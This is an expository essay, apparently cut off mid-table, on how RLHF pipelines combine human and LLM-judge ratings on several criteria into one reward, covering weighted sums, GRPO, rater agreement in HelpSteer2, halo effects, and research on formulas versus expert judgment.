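# Should multidimensional human judgments be collapsed into one reward?

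## How judgments on several criteria become one training signal

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers first train it on a vast body of existing text, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks, because at this stage it only continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on human judgments of its answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or grade answers, a numerical reward represents their judgments, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

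People who judge an answer usually care about several criteria at once, such as whether it is correct, safe, clear, and not too long. Standard RLHF uses one number per answer, so these judgments have to be combined somewhere between the rater and the finished system. Researchers disagree about how much is lost by combining them and about the drawbacks of delaying that step.

### The training pipeline

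Most later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking like this is an overall judgment, meaning a single rating or preference given without listing criteria.

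The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. The difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of two points means about 7.4 to 1.

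In the last step, the language model is trained on the reward model's scores. Researchers call the language model the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. No human takes part in this step. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because a policy that drifts too far tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, with several reward signals instead of one.

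The raters have changed more than the loop has. A language model, called a judge, now often scores answers in place of a person. It may use a rubric, which is a written checklist of criteria for answers to a given prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly.

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an update rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers (64 in the original experiments). The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average. The update makes the policy more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

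### Why training needs a ranking

For each sampled answer, the algorithm finds the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that answer more probable. It multiplies that direction by the answer's reward or, in later versions, by its advantage. A positive number raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, while the size of the number determines how strongly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this core update through the whole family of policy optimization algorithms.

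*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 annotators rate some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with a fifth rating for overall helpfulness. The four separate scores make up an answer's score profile. This profile can't directly serve as a training signal. If an answer is above average on correctness but below average on coherence, the profile alone doesn't determine whether training should make the answer more or less probable.

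Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that single numbers give a total ordering, in which any two options compare as better, worse or equal. Lists of numbers give only a partial ordering. When two options each lead on a different criterion, neither can be called best without information about priorities.

A scalarization supplies that information: it is any rule that turns a score profile into one number. The commonest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

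reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₖ × scoreₖ

Training doesn't strictly need a number for each answer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from pairs of answers labelled "better" and "worse" and need no explicit reward. But a person or formula still has to decide which answer is better, and if each is better on a different criterion, that decision weighs the criteria against each other, just as a sum would. A number is a convenient way to order the answers, and it also records how large the difference between them is.

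### Two answers, several winners

For example, a rater might score two answers to the same question from 0 to 4 on correctness and clarity. Answer A is entirely correct but hard to follow, so it gets 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity. Answer B gets 2 for each. Adding the scores with equal weights gives A 5 and B 4, so A wins.

Now let the weights sum to one, with w on correctness and 1 − w on clarity. A's total is 4w + (1 − w), or 1 + 3w. B's total is always 2 because its two scores are equal. So B wins when 1 + 3w < 2, which means correctness weighs less than one third. At w = 0.3, the totals are 1.9 for A and 2.0 for B. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of −1 for A and +1 for B. With equal weights, the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B.

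The rule for combining the scores, like the weights, is a choice. With the same ratings, B wins 2 to 1 if we compare each answer's lowest score, but the answers tie at 4 each if we multiply their scores.

Some comparisons don't need weights. Suppose answer C scores 2 for correctness and 1 for clarity. A matches it on clarity and beats it on correctness, so any sensible rule ranks A above C. A Pareto-dominates C, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The outcomes that no alternative dominates form the Pareto front, where no criterion can improve without another getting worse. Of these three answers, only A and B are on the front.

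*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) restates the textbook result that whatever maximizes a weighted sum with all weights positive lies on the Pareto front. If it did not, some alternative would be better on one criterion and no worse on the rest, and would therefore have a higher sum. If the scores are right and training finds the maximum, a weighted sum therefore picks one point on the front and never misses a chance to improve one criterion without worsening another.

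### Four places where the collapse can happen

Judgments on several criteria can be combined in the rater's head, in the reward model, in the training update, or at deployment, when the system has to give one answer.

For InstructGPT, contractors combined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness into a single ranking, using written instructions and their own judgment. The priorities changed between training and evaluation, though no weight in a formula records the change. The researchers put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because that was what the researchers really cared about.

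Researchers can estimate afterwards how raters implicitly combined the criteria. When Wang and colleagues fitted a linear regression of overall helpfulness on their four other criteria, those criteria explained 73% of its variance. Correctness had the strongest correlation with helpfulness, at 0.85, compared with 0.26 for verbosity. A weighted sum therefore approximates these raters' overall judgments fairly well, assuming that people can rate the criteria separately. The remaining 27% could come from noise, unlisted criteria, or a way of combining the criteria that fixed weights can't capture, and the regression can't separate these possibilities.

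If raters score the criteria separately, the scores can be combined at the next stage, in the reward model. According to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), the typical approach is to train one reward model per criterion and take a weighted sum of their outputs, using nonnegative weights that add up to one. Rubrics work in much the same way. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), a judge scores each item on the checklist and a separate component combines the scores, most simply as a weighted sum. That component could instead pass on the whole list of scores, or a verdict on which of two answers is better.

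Developers can collapse several criteria into one reward without summing scores, by choosing one criterion for each query. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The developers assigned each general query to either the helpfulness set or the safety set. For each of these queries, one criterion therefore has a weight of one and the other a weight of zero, and whoever sorts the queries sets those weights.

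Developers can also keep the rewards separate until the training update and combine them there. GDPO, for example, normalizes each criterion's advantages separately and then adds them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) still classes GDPO as reward-level scalarization, a broad group that covers most studies and includes the plain weighted sum. The paper distinguishes this group from gradient-level methods such as GAPO, which computes a separate parameter change for each criterion and then combines the changes. This requires one backward pass through the network for each criterion.

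The order in which scores are added and normalized can change the training signal, even when the ratings and weights stay the same. If we add the scores for answers A and B first, GRPO gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. If we normalize each criterion first, A gets +1 and B gets −1 on correctness, while A gets −1 and B gets +1 on clarity. Adding these with equal weights leaves both answers at zero, so the policy learns nothing from the pair.

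Deployment is the latest point at which the criteria can be combined. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes a policy that takes the weights as an input along with the prompt, so a user who cares mostly about brevity can say so and get a different answer from the same model. Training such a policy still involves weighted sums, but it uses a range of weights, and no single set is chosen until someone asks a question. A choice is needed then because each reply has only one level of detail and one degree of caution. A system could also show two candidate replies and let the user weigh the criteria by picking one.

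Keeping the criteria separate at one stage therefore only postpones combining them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) bases its whole approach on this premise. The combining may happen only implicitly, in a user's thinking, "but it nonetheless occurs".

The four places are not interchangeable, though, because a developer who has separate scores can add them up at any time, while one who has only overall judgments can only estimate the separate scores by regression. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build training data, states that a single reward makes training simpler but fixes one compromise between the criteria, while several objectives preserve more information but make training slower and less stable. This is a generalization over many methods, and the size of either drawback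 depends on the case.

### Stage, rule and chooser

Some collapse has to happen, so we should ask at which stage it should happen, by what rule, and who should choose that rule, rather than just whether to use one reward or many.

The case for collapsing criteria early, before training, is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Roijers and colleagues, who wrote their survey to promote methods that keep objectives apart, concede that several objectives pose no difficulty when the rule is a weighted sum and the weights are known in advance. One can apply the weights, run any standard algorithm, and get the policy that is best by that rule. The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further with his reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. The argument for waiting applies when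 the weights are not known in advance or the rule is not a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that must trade commuters' time against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning the whole system every morning may be infeasible, so it is better to prepare a set of plans that covers every possible price and choose among them once the price is known.

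Choosing a rule partly means choosing which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. Equal weights let A's perfect correctness offset its poor clarity, while the lowest-score rule doesn't let any strength offset a weakness. Adding scores is legitimate only under certain assumptions, for instance that a step from 1 to 2 on clarity is worth as much as a step from 3 to 4.

In practice, whoever writes the code often decides how to trade off the criteria, so it is easy to overlook who is choosing. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the usual routine with a water reservoir that must generate power, irrigate farmland and avoid floods. An engineer sets a penalty for flooding and a reward for power output, trains the controller, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that the engineer has to guess both how changing the numbers will alter the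 behaviour and what the people responsible for the reservoir would want. They would rather compute a range of good policies and let those people, in their example a government, choose among them knowing the consequences. For a language model, the possible choosers include the raters, the author of their instructions, the engineer who sets the weights, and the user. Collapsing the judgments into one reward before training rules out the user, who arrives only after training is over.

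## How consistently people rate separate criteria

Scoring criteria separately is useful only if the scores carry separate information. The regression that explained 73% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings rests on this assumption. Raters may disagree so much about a criterion that its scores are mostly noise. They may also agree only because a general impression of the answer decides every score, in which case five ratings give little more information than one. Rating data show both problems, and their size varies a lot between criteria.

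### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers that two raters score identically, but it comes out high for any criterion on which nearly every answer gets the same score. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of answers on clarity. Even if they did so at random, both would pass 81% of the answers and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

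kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 90% of answers, their kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 matters less than one between 0 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

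weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap under chance)

Single-rater reliability is a related measure. It is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from real differences between answers, with the rest coming from the rater's own error. Averaging several raters raises it. If one rater has reliability r and raters err independently, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

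reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Both measures depend on the answers as well as on the raters. Suppose a rater's errors have a variance of 0.5. If the true clarity of the answers has a variance of 1, reliability is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the answers are more alike in clarity, with a variance of 0.25, the same rater's reliability is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

### Agreement by criterion in HelpSteer2

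*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely annotators agreed on each criterion in the successor to the HelpSteer dataset. A pool of about 1,000 annotators scored two answers to each prompt on the same five scales used in HelpSteer. At least three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

The figures cover three stages. The "initial" figures describe the early annotations. Before the "improved" figures were calculated, the researchers and their contractor clarified the instructions for edge cases, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and had people review each annotation at least twice. They also kept only the three annotations that agreed best out of up to five. The "filtered" figures also leave out the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining annotators still differed by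 more than 2 points on helpfulness. By the end, the researchers had discarded about half of all annotations.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a paper on using reward models to select training data, later estimated single-rater reliability on the same dataset by comparing one annotator with the others. The table combines these estimates with the kappas and correlations from HelpSteer2.

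| Criterion | Kappa, initial | Kappa, improved | Kappa, filtered | Single-rater reliability | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.62 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.63 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.26 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.31 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.44 | 0.060 |

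Agreement rose on every criterion, but part of that rise comes from selecting which scores to keep. Suppose five annotators score an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. Keeping only the three closest scores, 3, 3 and 4, produces near-perfect agreement even though no annotator has become a better judge. It also changes the answer's label, the rounded mean, from 2 to 3.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that a single rater's reliability for helpfulness is 0.48 across all the raters and 0.78 across the three whose scores the dataset kept. These values are close to the first and last kappas, 0.465 and 0.791. Selection could therefore account for much of the rise in kappa, though clearer instructions probably helped too, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures. The last filter used only the helpfulness scores, and it raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness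 but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

The criteria still differ in reliability when scores are averaged across raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three raters per answer give a reliability of 0.84 for correctness but only 0.51 for coherence. Coherence would need twelve raters per answer to reach 0.8.

People may still be able to recognise an incoherent answer, but the dataset contains few of them. The average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for correctness. Verbosity and complexity fall in between on both spread and reliability, which is what we would expect if low reliability came largely from answers that hardly differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that on a sample of 90 HelpSteer2 answers, a constant guess that ignored the answer matched the human scores 60% of the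 time. The three inexpensive language models in the paper's main comparison, which did read the answers, matched the human scores 39% to 55% of the time.

The reason for the low reliability makes little difference for training, though. If a policy already writes coherently, differences in its coherence scores are mostly noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also estimate that about 64% of the variation in complexity scores lies between prompts. A hard question gets complex answers from every model. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't use that variation.

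Experts also agree more on some criteria than on others. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers in AI for chemistry rated 30 answers from an assistant that AstraZeneca uses. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence (staying within the assistant's intended role). For scope adherence, one expert marked a single answer as below target and another marked 13, so they evidently read the same definition differently.

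Pooling all four criteria gives a kappa of 0.54, which hides the low agreement on some of them. The pooled kappa is higher than the average of the four separate kappas because some criteria get higher scores than others overall, and raters who share that pattern appear to agree. A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can therefore look acceptable even when most of its criteria are rated unreliably. Raters can also agree on every score but disagree about which criterion matters most, and none of these statistics measures that disagreement.

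### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied army officers' ratings of their men and found that the scores for intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated too strongly and too evenly to be separate judgments. He concluded that an officer's general opinion of a man influenced every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. A correlation this high could reflect a halo effect, where a rater's judgment of one criterion influences the other, but it doesn't establish one, because wrong answers really are less helpful. Wang and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that once nearly all answers are coherent, their helpfulness depends on factual accuracy.

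The reliability of the scores can partly show whether raters' errors on the two criteria are related. Random errors lower the correlation between two sets of scores, so if the errors are unrelated, the correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The highest reliability estimate for helpfulness is 0.78 per rater, which implies 0.91 for the mean of three raters. Correctness has almost the same kappa, so its reliability should be similar, which would limit the correlation to about 0.91. The actual correlation is 0.943, so annotators who score an answer too high on correctness must tend to score it too high on helpfulness as well.

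Ratings of separate criteria can also share errors without a general impression influencing them. An annotator who misses a factual mistake will consistently overrate both the answer's correctness and its usefulness. An experiment can better separate these explanations by changing one quality of an answer and checking whether ratings of an unrelated quality change. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) applies this idea to rubrics. A response is edited until it passes or fails one criterion, and that criterion counts as redundant within its own rubric if verdicts on other criteria change too.

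### The experiments by Hosking and colleagues

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports experiments of this kind on human raters. The models used are now several generations old, such as Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command, so the error rates are out of date. The findings about raters' habits should hold up better.

In the main study, one group of crowdworkers read 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides and marked whether each contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, refusals, repetition and inconsistency with the request. A different group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Using separate groups prevents a rater's overall opinion from influencing that rater's own error marks, a problem HelpSteer2's design can't rule out.

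The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the error marks and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types affected the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four types, such as harmful content, occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the result doesn't mean raters would tolerate them.

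This seems to contradict HelpSteer2, where correctness predicts helpfulness almost perfectly, but the two study designs bias the results in opposite directions. When one person gives both scores, shared errors inflate the measured relationship. When different people give them, noise in the error marks weakens it, and Hosking's crowdworkers agreed less on factuality than on any other error type. The tasks and instructions also differed. The true influence of factual accuracy on overall judgments is probably somewhere between the two results, but we can't tell where from these datasets.

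The study also tested for a halo effect. Some of the answers were distractors, which the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these down for relevance. They also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although a summary is no less true because someone asked for a different one, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality in absolute terms. Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting stayed the same. The halo effect therefore appeared in criteria that take effort to check, but not in those a rater can judge at a glance.

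In a further experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively, and in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They estimated a higher rate of factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers estimated a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but they seemed unreliable.

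The researchers knew the hypothesis, so their own checks are not a neutral standard, and some of the error rates really did change with the style. Still, the two estimates moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain unless the crowdworkers' ratings were biased. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Assertiveness may raise those ratings, or better answers may simply sound more confident, but the correlation gives no reason to think that overall judgments are free of the bias.

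### Halo in language model judges

LLM judges share some of the human pattern. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.89 on HelpSteer2's helpfulness and complexity, but only 0.40 to 0.68 on coherence, the criterion on which people agree least. Agreement between judges also depends on how good the answers are. *Autorubric* (2026) compares the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on research reports from three AI systems. The kappa between the two judges is 0.65 for the clearly weakest system and 0.40 for the top-ranked one. This is a problem for training, because a policy's answers should come to resemble the top system's as it improves.

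Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo directly. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on its five official criteria. The average correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across individual judges and was 0.64 for the human scores. These raw correlations are weak evidence about halo, because students who write well tend to do well on every criterion.

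To remove that real association, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge tends to score both grammar and argument higher than predicted on the same essays, the residuals correlate, probably because the judge's general impression of each essay affects both scores. The residual correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

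It is unclear whether this is worse than the halo effect in human ratings. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as humans, but the human ratings were of different essays in another language. A later check on the same English essays reversed the result. On one set of essays, the median judge had a residual correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 to 0.59.

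But the same human raters had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli modelled them without the judges. This may be because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone who scored it. With eleven judges and two people, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' consensus, so when the people's overall opinion of an essay differs from that consensus, the difference ends up in their residuals. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved, which seems right.

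*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements of how well LLM judges' criterion scores explain their own overall verdicts. The scores explained 74% of the variance in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These figures already allow for nonlinear relationships and interactions between criteria, so no choice of fixed weights would raise the 10%. A high figure is ambiguous, since a judge may base its verdict on the criterion scores or let its verdict influence them. With a figure as low as 10%, adding up the criterion scores would produce quite different rewards from asking for an overall verdict.

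Better agreement among raters is easy to obtain with automated judges, but it does not necessarily make the ratings more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a procedure that clarifies a rubric's wording without using human labels. The judges agreed more with one another afterwards, but their agreement with human ratings showed no detectable change on any of three datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar gap on HelpSteer2, where the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between automated judges and 0.31 between those judges and the human scores. Both automated judges and people can agree because they share a mistake. For example, crowdworkers who all trust a confident tone will agree closely about which answers are factual, even when those answers are wrong.

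### Scoring one criterion at a time

An obvious remedy for halo is to have the judge score each criterion separately instead of all of them in a single reading. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges, using one call per criterion. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory and covered one kind of essay, but the reduction is large.

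Rao and Callison-Burch looked at accuracy instead. Three language models scored samples from nine datasets with human labels, once criterion by criterion and once with the whole rubric in view. In 23 of the 27 comparisons, accuracy didn't clearly differ. The other four split evenly:

- Reading the whole rubric was better by about 6 percentage points for two of the models on essays by English learners.
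- Separate questions were better by 4.5 points for one model on HelpSteer2, and by 5.3 points for another on long answers to everyday questions.

Switching from separate questions to the whole rubric changed 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, depending on the model, while just repeating the whole-rubric request on a subset changed 7% to 14%. Across all nine datasets, the whole-rubric request was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate for two of the models and made no clear difference for the third. Both gains came from the learners' essays, and without those essays neither method was clearly more accurate for any model.

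These findings are compatible because accuracy on single verdicts and correlation between errors are different quantities. The criteria are associated, so a general impression is often a good guide to a criterion that a judge finds hard to assess. Removing that impression can make errors more independent without making them rarer. Separate questions also cost more, though the increase is smaller than the number of requests suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, they cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as reading the whole rubric at once. The equivalent for human raters is Hosking's design, in which different people answer different questions, and it takes more of people's time.

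### Noisy scores and the choice of reward

Ratings like these weaken the case for separate rewards. In HelpSteer2, a correctness reward would largely duplicate a helpfulness reward, and a coherence reward would be mostly noise. An overall rating is about as reliable as the most reliable criterion and requires one question instead of five. Verbosity is the best candidate for a separate score, because annotators agree on it moderately well and it barely correlates with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues similarly argue for predicting all five scores because a reward model trained only on which answer people prefer may treat length as quality, while one also trained to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish the two.

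The same defects make a sum of the scores less trustworthy. If five equally noisy scores have independent errors, their mean has one fifth of the error variance of a single score. If the errors correlate at ρ, the fraction is (1 + 4ρ) / 5. Treating Sunkavalli's residuals as errors, a correlation of 0.31 leaves 45% of the variance, and 0.16, the level with separate calls, leaves 33%. A rubric with five criteria therefore gives much less protection against a judge's mistaken impression than five scores with independent errors would.

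A reward model learns from thousands of answers, so raters' independent errors largely average out, and this takes less data when the ratings are cleaner. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 and on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. On a standard test, the model picked the better of two answers in 88.8% of cases after training on HelpSteer2 and in 66.1% after training on HelpSteer. Better source answers may explain part of that gap. More data doesn't remove systematic errors, however. If raters consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will learn that mistake more precisely from more ratings, and it will reward confidence as if it were factuality.

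An overall rating contains the same bias, but it is harder to detect there. Hosking and colleagues could measure it because they had asked about factual errors separately and could check the answers against the facts. Nobody can check a 4 out of 5 for overall quality that way. A separate correctness score is therefore useful even when raters judge correctness poorly, because a developer can compare it with an expert's check or a program's result and then replace the raters on that criterion alone.

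## Whether the rater or a formula should weigh the criteria

Once an answer has a score on each criterion, a rater can weigh the criteria by giving an overall judgment, or a formula can combine the scores. The choice depends partly on why raters disagree. Two raters may score an answer differently on some criterion, or they may give it the same scores but disagree about how much each criterion matters. Clearer definitions and fact-checking can reduce disagreement over scores, but not over priorities.

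### Disagreement over scores and over priorities

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare answers on individual criteria and to choose an overall winner, so that they could compare the two kinds of judgment. In one case, a user wants to complete a rhyme that starts "Off with your" and "Dance till your". Answer A says the rhyme is unfamiliar, offers a couplet anyway, and asks for more context. Answer B gives only a two-line rhyme. All seven human raters found A more hedged and B more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B.

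The most likely explanation is that the raters valued caution and directness differently. But the study asked about only two criteria in this case, and some raters may have just liked one rhyme better. Raters also marked which answer was more direct but not by how much, so those who agreed on that could still have disagreed about the size of the difference.

The researchers chose the 23 human cases by hand, 21 of them because language models disagreed about the winner. On those 21, pairs of human raters agreed 92.8% of the time about individual criteria and 57.6% of the time about the winner.

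The larger part of the study used 21 language models as judges on about 50,000 pairs of answers and 87 criteria. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the criterion comparisons, excluding those where a judge gave no clear verdict or changed it when the two answers swapped places. Agreement was much lower on two important criteria, factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer (66.0%), where guessing would give about 50%. Many disputes about the winner are therefore partly disputes about facts. But even when two judges agreed on at least 20 criteria and conflicted on none, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

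Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement among human annotators. They studied the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair:

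| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Two annotators can agree on which answer is longer but disagree on whether longer is better, so no single weight on length, positive or negative, suits both. When a prompt is ambiguous, annotators may be scoring the answers against different tasks. Errors are the only cause of disagreement in the table that fact-checking could clearly remove. The researchers inferred these causes from the text and agreed with one another moderately, with kappas just under 0.6.

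A reward model trained on aggregated ratings hides most of the disagreement among annotators. On HelpSteer2, one such model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on the better one. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, it still predicted a gap of 1.34 points. Training would therefore push the policy toward the higher-scoring answer nearly as strongly in the disputed cases as in the agreed ones.

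### Estimating a rater's implicit weights

The regression on HelpSteer's ratings estimated the weights implicit in raters' scores for overall helpfulness. If a rater instead chooses between two answers, the usual model is a logistic regression:

log odds of choosing A = b + w₁ × (A's lead on criterion 1) + … + wₖ × (A's lead on criterion k)

The fitted weights are the ones that best predict the rater's choices. If correctness has a weight of 1 and clarity has 0.5, a two-point deficit in clarity cancels a one-point lead in correctness. The weights describe the rater's choices and don't imply that the rater adds anything up.

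When Cao and colleagues fitted weights for their language model judges, separate halves of the data gave nearly the same weights for each judge, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. The correlation fell to 0.58 when the researchers used the same criterion judgments for every judge, so differences in how the judges scored the criteria don't explain the disagreement. Each judge seems to weigh the criteria consistently, but differently from the others.

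There is less evidence about people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories on five criteria and overall. Pairs of students agreed on 51.9% of overall choices, barely above chance. For six of the students, the overall choice closely followed at least one criterion, so they weren't answering at random, though a halo effect could explain some of that match. A separate regression for each student suggested that two relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the criteria. Each regression estimates five weights from only 60 choices, and the paper treats these groupings as exploratory.

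If the weights change a lot from one sample to the next, the rater's priorities may be inconsistent, or the data may not separate two of the criteria. Suppose each answer's correctness score equals its completeness score. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 then predict the same choices as weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Distinguishing them would require answers that are correct but incomplete, or complete but incorrect.

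A poor fit is also ambiguous, as with the 27% of variance that the HelpSteer regression left unexplained. Asking the rater to judge the same answers again helps explain it. If the rater repeats the judgments that the formula failed to predict, the formula is missing something systematic.

Sometimes a very simple formula fits people's overall judgments well. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared pairs of speech recordings on five criteria and overall. A model with separate weights for the criteria predicted 92.1% of the majority's overall choices, no better than an equal-weight sum. The researchers had excluded pairs without a clear overall majority, which probably made prediction easier.

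### Formulas against expert judgment

Predicting a rater's choices doesn't show whether the rater or the formula weighs the criteria better. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by having both predict outcomes that researchers could later check. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such comparisons. After a statistical error in one of them was corrected, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. In a later analysis of 136 studies, no more than 5% favoured the clinicians, according to Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

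In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked how much the choice of weights matters. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies.

| Outcome | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
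| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
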